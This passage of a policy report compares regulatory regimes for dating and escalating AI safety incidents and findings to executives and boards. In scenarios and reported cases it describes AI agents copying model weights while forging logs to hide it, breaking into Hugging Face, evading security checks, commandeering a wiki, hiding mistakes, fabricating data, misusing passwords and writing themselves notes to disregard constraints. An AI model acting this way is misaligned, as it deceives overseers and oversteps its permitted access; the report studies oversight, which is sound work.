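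The case's legal weight is less certain. NYU SEED's *First American Financial Corporation*, an entry in a database of SEC enforcement actions, records it as a settled administrative order, so no court tested the SEC's reading of the rule. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed a similar claim against the software company SolarWinds. Staff there had underrated two security incidents and so had not reported them to executives, and the judge held that these mistakes alone did not show that the controls were deficient. First American's data-entry mistake looks much like those at SolarWinds, but its case was worse in other ways. The SEC also faulted it for having no disclosure controls for cybersecurity, and two executives had not mentioned the flaw in meetings.

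### Cyber incidents and the four-day deadline

Since December 2023, Form 8-K has had a separate item, 1.05, for cyber incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that a listed company must disclose an incident within four business days after determining that it is material. Material means, roughly, that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Like the carmaker's, this deadline runs from the company's own conclusion, so a company that decides on a Thursday normally has until the following Wednesday to disclose. The SEC requires the company to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but no rule sets a fixed deadline for deciding.

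Companies can also report an incident voluntarily under Item 8.01, which has no deadline. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of filing data, gives the example of Upbound Group, which did this in 2026, calling its incidents "not material" on the facts it had and promising to reassess. River Financial Corp used Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026 and later amended its report three times. Such amendments are a reasonable way to handle early uncertainty, because each version is dated and shows what the company said it knew at the time.

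Item 1.05 covers some AI incidents but not others, because the SEC defines a cyber incident as an unauthorised event that endangers the company's own information systems or the data on them. If thieves copied the files that make up a developer's best model, that would count. If the developer's model broke into another company's servers, the victim would clearly have had a cyber incident, but the developer might not have. A test showing that a model is unusually good at breaking into servers would not count.

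Banking groups petitioned the SEC to rescind the item. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists letters on the petition from a bank, a manufacturers' association and several consumer groups. The SEC planned to propose a wider reform of its disclosure rules in autumn 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*.

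### Which AI developers these rules cover

Anthropic now has to follow the SEC's rules for listed companies. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If its financial year follows the calendar year, management should make its first quarterly evaluation of disclosure controls as of 31 December.

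OpenAI is still private, so neither Rule 13a-15 nor Item 1.05 applies to it. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company had moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has been listed for years, as have Microsoft and Meta. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

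Being listed may bring fewer safety findings to the chief executive than one might expect. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, counting only shares already issued, and its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion. An incident that cost $20 million would barely show in its accounts, even if the behaviour behind it alarmed the company's safety researchers. Cost is only part of materiality, since an investor would also care about a regulator's reaction or the loss of customers' trust. But materiality still depends on what matters to investors, and a finding can be important for public safety long before it affects the share price.

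Rule 13a-15 also does not require companies to report information beyond management. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, elects four of the seven directors. The rule does not require Anthropic to pass anything to the Trust or to those directors.

### Responsibility assigned in advance

British financial regulation settles who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, the regulator holds a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, listing what that manager is answerable for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can punish the manager for not taking the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament first meant to make managers prove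 that they had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 it put the burden of proof on the regulators.

This test makes ignorance a much weaker defence than it is for an officer under Part 21. A senior manager who did not hear about a problem may have to explain why there was no arrangement for telling them. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018 had left customers unable to use their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. The conduct rule for senior managers that he broke also uses the phrase "reasonable steps".

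The weakness is that nobody knows for certain what was reasonable until a regulator or tribunal decides. Cautious managers therefore keep many dated records of their diligence, though some of those records will exist mainly to protect the manager.

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's safety management rule, 14 CFR Part 5, requires each company it covers to identify an accountable executive who has final authority over the company's operations, controls their budget and staffing, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety performance. Other managers must report regularly to this executive on how the safety system is working, and the executive must review the results and order improvements. The agency wrote the rule for airlines in 2015 and extended it in 2024 to charter operators and some aircraft makers.

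An AI developer that used this definition could not give the role to a head of safety who had no power to stop a training run, and it would have to work out who does have that power. However, Part 5 does little to establish when the accountable executive learned of a particular hazard. "Regularly" sets no deadline for reporting an individual hazard, and an executive who reads a good quarterly summary may never see the report that later turns out to matter.

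### What an AI developer could copy

A developer could almost immediately name an executive to receive safety findings and require a dated confirmation when each one arrives. The executive would need the power to halt tests or delay a release, and a deputy would receive and confirm findings during absences. The developer could do this without first settling what makes an AI system dangerous, and it would take little more than a few minutes of an executive's time.

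Part 21's time limits are a poor fit for AI companies. In the invented case of the AI agent and the password, the researcher wrote down her conclusion on 11 March and the chief executive read it on 20 March. If those dates fell in 2026 and her note counted as discovery, Part 21 would have given the company until 15 May to inform the chief executive. Sixty days may be sensible for testing steel in a laboratory, but an agent can repeat the same behaviour many times in an afternoon. Adopting only the limit of five working days would not help much either. Counted from her email of 12 March, it would have ended on 19 March, one day before the chief executive read her conclusion.

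The definition of a defect is the hardest part to transfer to AI. A contract specifies the valve's steel, so engineers who disagree about whether there is a deviation can look it up. Something similar is possible for an AI agent if the developer has written down what it may do. If the instructions for a test list the systems the agent may enter, entering any other system is a deviation. But a model that turns out to be very good at finding passwords has not deviated from any requirement unless somebody set a limit on that ability beforehand. Deciding whether a finding is serious is even harder than identifying a deviation. The threshold in Part 21 is whether there could be a major reduction in the protection that a regulated plant provides, and general-purpose models have no agreed level of protection to measure a reduction against.

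If the definition is vague, staff will report too much or too little. An executive who receives every flagged session will soon start skimming. If staff pass on only what they consider serious, the system depends on a junior employee judging correctly early on, when there is the least evidence. At First American, one wrong rating doubled the time allowed for a repair, and at SolarWinds, similar errors kept incidents from reaching executives.

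A developer could avoid some of this by starting the clock when someone writes down a concern, before anyone decides whether there is a defect. Once a member of the evaluation staff wrote that a finding might matter for safety, the named executive would have to receive the note within, say, one working day. Staff could go on investigating and send an interim report if they had not finished by a fixed date, as nuclear suppliers do. The executive would see some false alarms. A concern that nobody wrote down would still not start the clock, and engineers might hesitate to write one down if they knew an executive would receive it the next day.

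## What AI laws require to be dated and passed upward

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the state and to share some staff concerns with their officers and directors. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own reporting rules.

The American laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies its stricter duties only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. New York's governor signed the first version of the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE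 Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The EU's AI Act sets the duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a summary for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies bound by the Code's safety chapter. Meta did not sign the Code and has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

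| Law | What starts the deadline | Time to report | What the company must keep | What leaders must receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Unredacted versions of published documents, for 5 years | Staff concerns, at least once a quarter |
| New York, RAISE Act | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | As in California | Nothing specified |
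| Illinois, SB 315 | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California | As in California, plus audit reports for as long as a model is deployed and 5 years more | Staff concerns, at least once a quarter |
| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Incident documentation, for at least 5 years | No set schedule; responsibilities defined at each level |

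### What counts as an incident

The three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they all define in the same way. Most of the definition concerns actual harm. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model) and loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. It also covers catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Finally, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

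These laws would not require a developer to report the theft of its best model's weights if nobody was hurt. Safety findings also fall outside the definition of a reportable incident. A large developer has to summarise its risk assessment when it releases a model, and it has to send the state periodic summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use. But no deadline runs from the day its researchers learn, for example, that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

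The EU Code covers more kinds of harm. Kodama and Chen give the reporting deadlines as two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of model weights, so a signatory would have to report the stolen model within five days even if nobody was hurt.

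### When the deadline starts

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law does not define discovery or specify whose discovery counts, whereas under the medical device rule any employee's awareness is enough. A court would probably attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, as is usual, but it would still have to decide whether an employee who saw something odd in a log had discovered a critical safety incident.

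The 24-hour deadline depends on a further judgement, because it starts when the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell the appropriate authority, such as the police.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on signing the first version described the 72 hours as running from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. Under that wording alone, a developer could have postponed its report by delaying the determination, as a carmaker can. The final text, the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), adds a second starting point, the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident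 has occurred.

The word "or" connects the two starting points, so a developer might argue that it can choose the later one. That reading would make the reasonable-belief test nearly useless, because a developer could always wait for its own determination. Counting from whichever comes first is more sensible. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids the problem by leaving out the determination and counting the 72 hours only from when the developer learns the facts.

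Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The Code sets fixed deadlines in days, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

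Article 73 applies to a different group, the providers of high-risk AI systems such as software that ranks job applicants. They must report an incident to national authorities once they have established a link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They can take some time to look for the cause, but they must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or sooner if it involves a death or disruption of critical infrastructure.

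### An incident seen on day 0 and understood on day 20

Suppose a developer sells a model in the EU and also uses it as a coding agent inside the company. On day 0 an engineer notices false entries in the agent's activity log and sees that a large encrypted file left the company's network in the same hour. She assumes a backup has gone wrong and opens a ticket, which nobody reads for almost three weeks. On day 20 her manager realises that the file contained the model's weights and that the agent had written the false entries to hide the copying.

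The table gives the developer's last day to report on time, assuming that all the laws are in force, that the deception was serious enough to count under the American state laws, and that the EU's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches applies.

| Law | If the engineer's day counts | If the manager's day counts |
|---|---|---|
| California | Day 15 | Day 35 |
| New York and Illinois | Day 3 | Day 23 |
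| EU Code | Day 5 | Day 25 |

If the deadlines run from the engineer's day, the developer was already five days late in California, 15 in the EU, and 17 in New York and Illinois by the time her manager understood what had happened.

In California, the developer could reasonably argue that it discovered the incident on day 20. The engineer had found false log entries earlier, but she did not think that the agent had deceived anyone, and "discovering" an incident seems to require some understanding of it. Her ticket would support the company if it read "backup fault?", but if she had written "did the agent do this on purpose?", a prosecutor could argue that the company had discovered the deception on day 0 and failed to follow it up.

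The New York and Illinois laws give the regulator a better argument for day 0. Their test is whether the company had learned facts that would support a reasonable belief, even if no employee held that belief. The engineer had seen both facts. The company could reply that a faulty backup would explain them equally well, so much would depend on what a competent security analyst would have concluded from them. If the engineer had seen only the log entries and a colleague in the network team had seen only the file, the regulator would also need to rely on the disputed idea of collective knowledge.

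Suppose the company's safety committee formally concludes on day 30 that this was a critical safety incident. If developers in New York could choose the later starting point, the report would be due on day 33, ten days after the deadline based on the manager's understanding. In California, the company might similarly argue that it could not discover a *critical safety* incident until someone had assessed whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. That argument seems weak, because the manager knew on day 20 that the agent had copied the weights and hidden the copying, and SB 53 lets a developer amend its report as it learns more.

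Under the EU Code, day 20 looks more likely than day 0, because the engineer did not connect the missing file with the model. The EU's guidelines on personal data breaches would support the same date, but they also call for prompt investigation, and a regulator that followed them on that point too would disapprove of a ticket going unread for 20 days.

The developer could meet or miss every deadline in the table without its chief executive hearing about the agent.

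### What goes into the record

SB 53 requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it arose from internal use of a model. New York and Illinois require the same four items. The list does not include the date of discovery, which is when California's deadline starts to run. In the example, the Office of Emergency Services could receive a report on day 35 about an incident on day 0 and be unable to tell whether the developer was on time or 20 days late.

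The states could fix this without new legislation, because the four required items are a minimum. New York's new AI office may also make rules and consider requiring further information after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). Two extra fields would help, one for the date anyone at the company first noticed the behaviour and one for the date a named executive heard of it.

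Developers may black out trade secrets and other sensitive material in the safety documents they publish, but SB 53 requires them to keep the hidden material for five years. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law have the same rule. The rule covers only the hidden material, so it does not require the company to keep the engineer's ticket, which was never part of a published document. Other laws might, for example once the company expects a lawsuit.

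The EU Code is more useful to an investigator. Signatories must track and document serious incidents and keep the documentation for at least five years. They must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. An honest report on the example would have to explain why nobody read the ticket for so long. It might still omit the date the chief executive learned of the theft, since that played no part in causing it.

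All three states also require large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. In California a developer can set another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, while in New York the state has to agree to it. A developer that has made no assessment has no summary to send. Each summary leaves a dated copy outside the company that executives cannot later revise. The copy shows that the company had made an assessment by that date, but not that any particular leader had read it.

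All three laws also prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, so dates matter here too. Suppose the chief executive in the example announces on day 10 that no model has ever got round the company's monitoring. Whether the statement was made in good faith depends on what the chief executive had heard by then, and whether it was reasonable may depend on how the company passes information up. First American's executives similarly approved a statement without knowing about their own staff's report.

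Developers can create additional legal duties for themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Kodama and Chen point out that the framework's commitments are legally binding, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework promised that a named executive would confirm receipt of every serious finding within a day, California's attorney general could sue when the executive failed to do so. The penalty also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave such promises out or make them vague.

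In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations. In all three states, these penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the Acts set no penalty if they don't.

### Staff concerns and the quarterly deadline

California's Labor Code contains the most direct requirement to get safety information to a developer's leadership. SB 53 added section 1107.1, which requires each large frontier developer to have a reasonable internal process for certain employees to report concerns anonymously. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.

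Employees learn from the monthly update that their reports have arrived, which fills the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found. The updates also form a dated record, so if the first one arrives on 1 May and describes an investigation, the company can hardly claim in June that nobody had seen the warning. Because the employee may be anonymous, the company needs a system that delivers its replies without revealing who she is.

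The quarterly deadline allows a much longer delay. Suppose a safety researcher sends in a warning on 1 April, the day after the company's last briefing for its officers and directors. If the next briefing is on 30 June, the officers and directors hear of the warning 90 days after she sent it. She should have received updates on the investigation in May and June, before any director had to be told about it.

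Read literally, the law allows an even longer wait, because it requires sharing once *each quarter*, not once every three months. A company could brief its leaders on 2 January and next on 30 June, so a warning sent on 3 January would reach them 178 days later. A court might reject that reading, and a sensible company would not rely on it. But even the ordinary wait of up to three months is much longer than the five working days within which American regulators assume a chief executive will learn of a dangerous product such as a vacuum cleaner.

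The law does not connect this schedule to the incident deadlines. If the researcher's warning described a critical safety incident, the company would arguably have discovered the incident when the person running the channel read the warning. The company would then have to report the incident to the state within 15 days, possibly ten weeks before the directors had to see the warning.

"Shared with" is a weak test of receipt. A company could meet it by putting the disclosures in a folder of board papers, because the law does not require anyone to open the folder, confirm reading it or record a discussion in the minutes. The law does require the company to share the disclosures and responses themselves, so a slide with the summary "four concerns received, three closed" should not be enough. Directors who see the researcher's own words next to the company's response can judge whether it addresses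 her concern.

The requirement also covers only concerns raised by a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Evaluation staff would normally qualify, but the engineer in the example might not if her job was to maintain the company's backups. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law on frontier models. This test is easier to meet than the one for protection from retaliation under the same section, which requires "reasonable cause to believe". An employee could therefore use the internal channel properly and still be unsure whether the section protects her. California's general whistleblower law covers some of the gap.

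The company does not have to share a disclosure with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing, since that person might try to identify the employee or influence the investigation. However, the text does not forbid sharing it. The company's own procedures determine whether the accused executive sees the complaint, although any retaliation that followed could break the law.

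The exception for accused executives complicates the record of who knew. An accused chief executive may truthfully say that the disclosure never arrived, and a blank receipt date would not show whether it was withheld or someone forgot to send it. The company should therefore record that it withheld the disclosure, who decided this and when. The other officers and directors must still receive it, which works well when the accusation concerns one executive. But a warning that the entire leadership has ignored a danger may amount to an allegation against all of them, and on a literal reading, the company would then not have to show it to any of them.

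The duty to share staff concerns with directors is less certain to be enforced than the duty to report incidents. SB 53's $1 million penalty applies to violations such as failing to report an incident, but not to failing to share staff concerns. Section 1107.1 instead refers to civil actions by employees, in which a court can order the company to act and award lawyers' fees. An employee would have trouble suing over a missed briefing, because she is unlikely to know what the directors received.

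Illinois copied the channel almost exactly, including the quarterly sharing and the exception, but New York did not. The final RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York does require each large developer to name three contacts for official inquiries, but none of them has to be an executive.

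### Auditors and assigned responsibilities

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated senior people to carry out its safety framework and given them enough power. A developer whose head of safety could not stop a release might have to explain why to the auditor.

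The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks and published reports. Incident deadlines and the channel for staff concerns are in other sections, so an auditor has no express duty to check whether directors received those concerns on time. But the framework must describe the company's governance practices and how it responds to critical safety incidents. If that description includes how findings reach the board, the auditor can ask for the dates. The auditor is entitled to all the material reasonably needed for the work, but the company may restrict copying and note-taking to protect its secrets, which would make it harder to compare entries across systems.

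The EU Code requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing serious risks from their models at every level of the organisation, including oversight at board level. Kodama and Chen add that signatories must maintain channels for concerns, allow staff to challenge risk decisions, and keep risk managers independent. As under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, an investigator can at least find out who should have known, which helps when several executives each say that somebody else was responsible.

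### Models that never go on sale

The European duties may apply only to models that the developer has released. OpenAI has said that the main model behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was an internal research model that it never placed on the market. The Next Web argues that Article 55's duties apply only once a model is on the market, so Europe's reporting rules may not cover that model.

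The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports this view. As Kodama and Chen quote it, the definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. A model that a company is still testing seems a clear example. There is also a practical case for the exclusion, since the Act mainly regulates products, and laboratories run many experiments that never affect anyone outside.

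There are at least three arguments on the other side. One is that OpenAI described the research model as the primary driver of the intrusion, not the only model involved. If a model already on sale in the EU played even a small part, OpenAI might have to report the incident because of that model.

Another argument is that the research model may not legally be a separate model. Under the Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI, a model's lifecycle begins with its large initial training run and includes further training by the same company. If OpenAI built its research model on the same initial run as a product it already sold, the two could count as one model.

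The third argument comes from the Act's introductory recitals, which suggest that a model may count as on the market when a company uses it internally in a way that is essential to a product or service for others. An internal agent that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot could qualify. A model taking part in a test is a much weaker case, so this argument probably has little bearing on the Hugging Face incident. It could matter a great deal for the agents that developers use in their daily work.

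The product-based reading is more natural for a research model that shares nothing with anything on sale, but it is hard to defend as policy. Developers use their newest models internally before customers see them, when outsiders have little chance of noticing a problem. The damage the break-in did to Hugging Face also did not depend on whether OpenAI later sold the model responsible.

The American laws cover internal models. They apply to any frontier model a company has trained, and the incident form must show whether an incident arose from internal use. But they define an incident narrowly. An intrusion that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion of damage counts only if it fits the deception category. The Next Web reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, found that OpenAI's agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. Evading OpenAI's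 own checks might count if the agents used deception and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. But OpenAI could argue that this happened in a test designed to produce such behaviour, and lawyers would then have to examine the purpose of the test.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked AI agents to do and what the agents did. Such records would give investigators precise times for the agents' actions, including for a model that never went on sale. They would not show when anyone senior at OpenAI heard about those actions unless the company also published its internal messages.

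## How AI developers pass findings to executives and boards

AI laws mostly leave each company to decide how safety findings reach its leaders. The largest developers publish safety frameworks that describe parts of this process. These frameworks usually identify who decides whether to release a model, but contain much less detail about how quickly a finding must reach that person or how anyone could later prove that it did.

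The frameworks are also only summaries. OpenAI, for example, publicly outlines its incident response plan, and the full plan may well contain names and deadlines that the outline omits. Companies may do things that their public documents leave out, but outsiders cannot check.

### A test result at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI tests a model before release and finds that it is much better than the previous one at breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy from April 2025, covers this finding because cybersecurity is one of three areas in which the company tracks dangerous abilities. The other two are AI's ability to improve itself and the combined area of biology and chemistry.

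At OpenAI, staff write up the results in a Capabilities Report and describe the protections around the model in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges how capable the model is and how much risk remains with the protections in place. The group then recommends a next step, such as approving the release, running more tests or strengthening the protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

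The group only advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make a decision without the group's participation. This arrangement is defensible because it leaves responsibility with somebody who can stop a release, much like the accountable executive in American aviation. But an investigator cannot assume that the group made a recommendation before every decision.

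OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company also documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. Together, these records should show when the group had the finding about the hacking ability, what it recommended and why the company went ahead.

There may be no record of when the chief executive received the recommendation, because neither framework requires one. The option to designate somebody else makes the timing even harder to establish. If the chief executive hands a decision to a colleague and nobody dates the handover, each can later say that the other was the one who needed to know.

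Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. A researcher could use this to check whether her result was still recognisable when it reached the group, but she would have to think to ask. When a danger arises suddenly, the group handles the report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. The framework sets no time limit in hours or days for either the standard process or this fast track.

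The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from leadership. The board can also reverse a decision. These are strong powers, but the framework's rules on decision-making do not list any findings that somebody must send to the committee without being asked, and directors are unlikely to request a report on a test they don't know about.

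### An alert at OpenAI

Tests before a release follow a schedule and end in a decision, but an alert about an agent's behaviour can arrive at any time. OpenAI handles such alerts under a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, outlines the plan. OpenAI may learn of a potential incident through automated monitoring or from an employee, a customer, a regulator or the press. Staff then assess whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident, decide how severe it is and notify "appropriate internal teams".

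The outline names no executive whom staff must tell and sets no internal deadline. The document is also OpenAI's official safety framework under California's SB 53, but the state cannot penalise the company for breaking a commitment that it did not make. The document is more precise about changes to its own text. OpenAI must present material changes, including any to the incident procedure, to the Safety and Security Committee and publish its reasons within 30 days. The document does not guarantee that the committee will hear about an incident.

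OpenAI also has more than one board. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of the company's models in the EU, and its directors oversee serious risks for European purposes. An entry reading "board informed" could refer to those directors or to the OpenAI Foundation's board, and one board can be informed without the other.

In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs had contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. It announced a new protocol for misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. The protocol will become part of its incident response plan.

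The protocol will require certain behaviours to be escalated and set a response for each level of severity. OpenAI's examples of these behaviours are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. The protocol will also specify which teams must take part in a response and who can pause an activity, isolate a system, coordinate notice to affected outsiders and approve a restart.

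Most of this was still a plan when OpenAI announced it. The company wrote that it "is developing" the severity triggers and "will identify" the teams. If the finished protocol names the people with these powers, it will do much to settle whose knowledge matters. In the announcement, the company did not promise that anyone would record when those people received the information.

OpenAI uses software to check models' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft or sabotage. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the software detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

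Suppose the software detects an agent collecting passwords at 02:00. A responder should get a page by 02:30, and the run should stop by 03:00 unless the responders have ruled out a real problem. This schedule suits AI far better than the 60 days nuclear suppliers have, and it works because the responders can stop the run without first contacting an executive.

If the decision to stop is delegated, the chief executive may hear about the agent the next morning, the next month or not at all. OpenAI is also building tools to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, so in some cases no person will have decided to stop it. The restart is a better time to involve leadership, because the emergency is over by then. After a severe alert, a company could require a named executive to confirm having read the responders' account before the run resumes. This would create a dated record that the executive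 had the account while they could still decide whether to resume.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on its models' behaviour. The company described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". According to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), OpenAI had promised the framework after outsiders revealed that its agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board.

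The framework mainly covers public disclosure, but it also lets any employee flag a case internally. The flags go to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. This could avoid a common obstacle, since an engineer does not first have to persuade a manager that something odd counts as a security incident. However, the published accounts mention no requirement for these leaders to tell the chief executive or the board.

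Investigators put each case on one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little more work within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) adds that the Hugging Face intrusion, the company's best-known incident, would have been on the complex track, so neither target would have applied to it.

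Leaving complex cases open is reasonable because publishing too early could expose a weakness that another company has not yet fixed. But a case's complexity can also become a reason to delay publication indefinitely. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing a short notice with the date of the flag, and then the full report when it is ready.

The deadline also depends on when the six days begin. Suppose an employee flags a case on Monday 2 November 2026, and investigators decide on Monday 16 November that it is ready for disclosure. The report is due on 24 November if the six days run from that decision, but on 10 November, before the investigators have decided, if they run from the flag. Counting from the decision has the same weakness as the car-safety rule, because slow work postpones the deadline.

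In the six initial cases, models hid mistakes, fabricated data, used exposed passwords without permission or shared files where they should not have. During the training of one unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 instances in which the model edited summaries of its own work, adding notes to itself to disregard its normal constraints. The earliest example in the set dates from October 2025, about 11 months before publication. That interval runs from the behaviour to its disclosure, so it does not show how long OpenAI took to notice the behaviour or how soon any leader heard about it.

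ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that each account published under OpenAI's framework includes what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the behaviour. Adding the dates when the company discovered the behaviour and when a named executive received the finding would take two lines. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the company cautioned that the six cases were not a full account of those it knew about. Any average delay calculated from them could therefore be badly misleading.

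### Anthropic

The version of Anthropic's main document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 had an unusually clear rule about informing the board. Staff sent their report on a model's abilities to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. If those two decided that the company could go ahead, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first.

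That rule did not set a number of days, but it required the directors to have the report by the time the model was released. If Anthropic released a model on 10 June, the directors should have had the report by that date, and an investigator would need to know only the release date to hold the company to the deadline. The rule also gave the Trust information that stock-market law does not require the company to pass on. But the word "share" is as weak a test of receipt here as it is in California's law on staff concerns.

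Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to one or more directors if the complaint was about the officer. The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches, a requirement as vague as the one in the American aviation rule.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It kept the officer and the reporting channel, but based the new version on Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of the company's models and how it is managing them. It planned to publish one every three to six months. Like the risk summaries that American states require, each report leaves a dated copy outside the company. But a finding made the day after one report might not appear in public for six months.

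The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's earlier promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's report card on AI companies, recommends restoring that promise. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have loosened similar pledges. These changes limit what a receipt date can prove. A leader who receives a result at which the company promised to stop, and carries on, has clearly broken the promise. But if the leader may weigh the result against what competitors are doing, the date shows only that the leader could have begun to do so.

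### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

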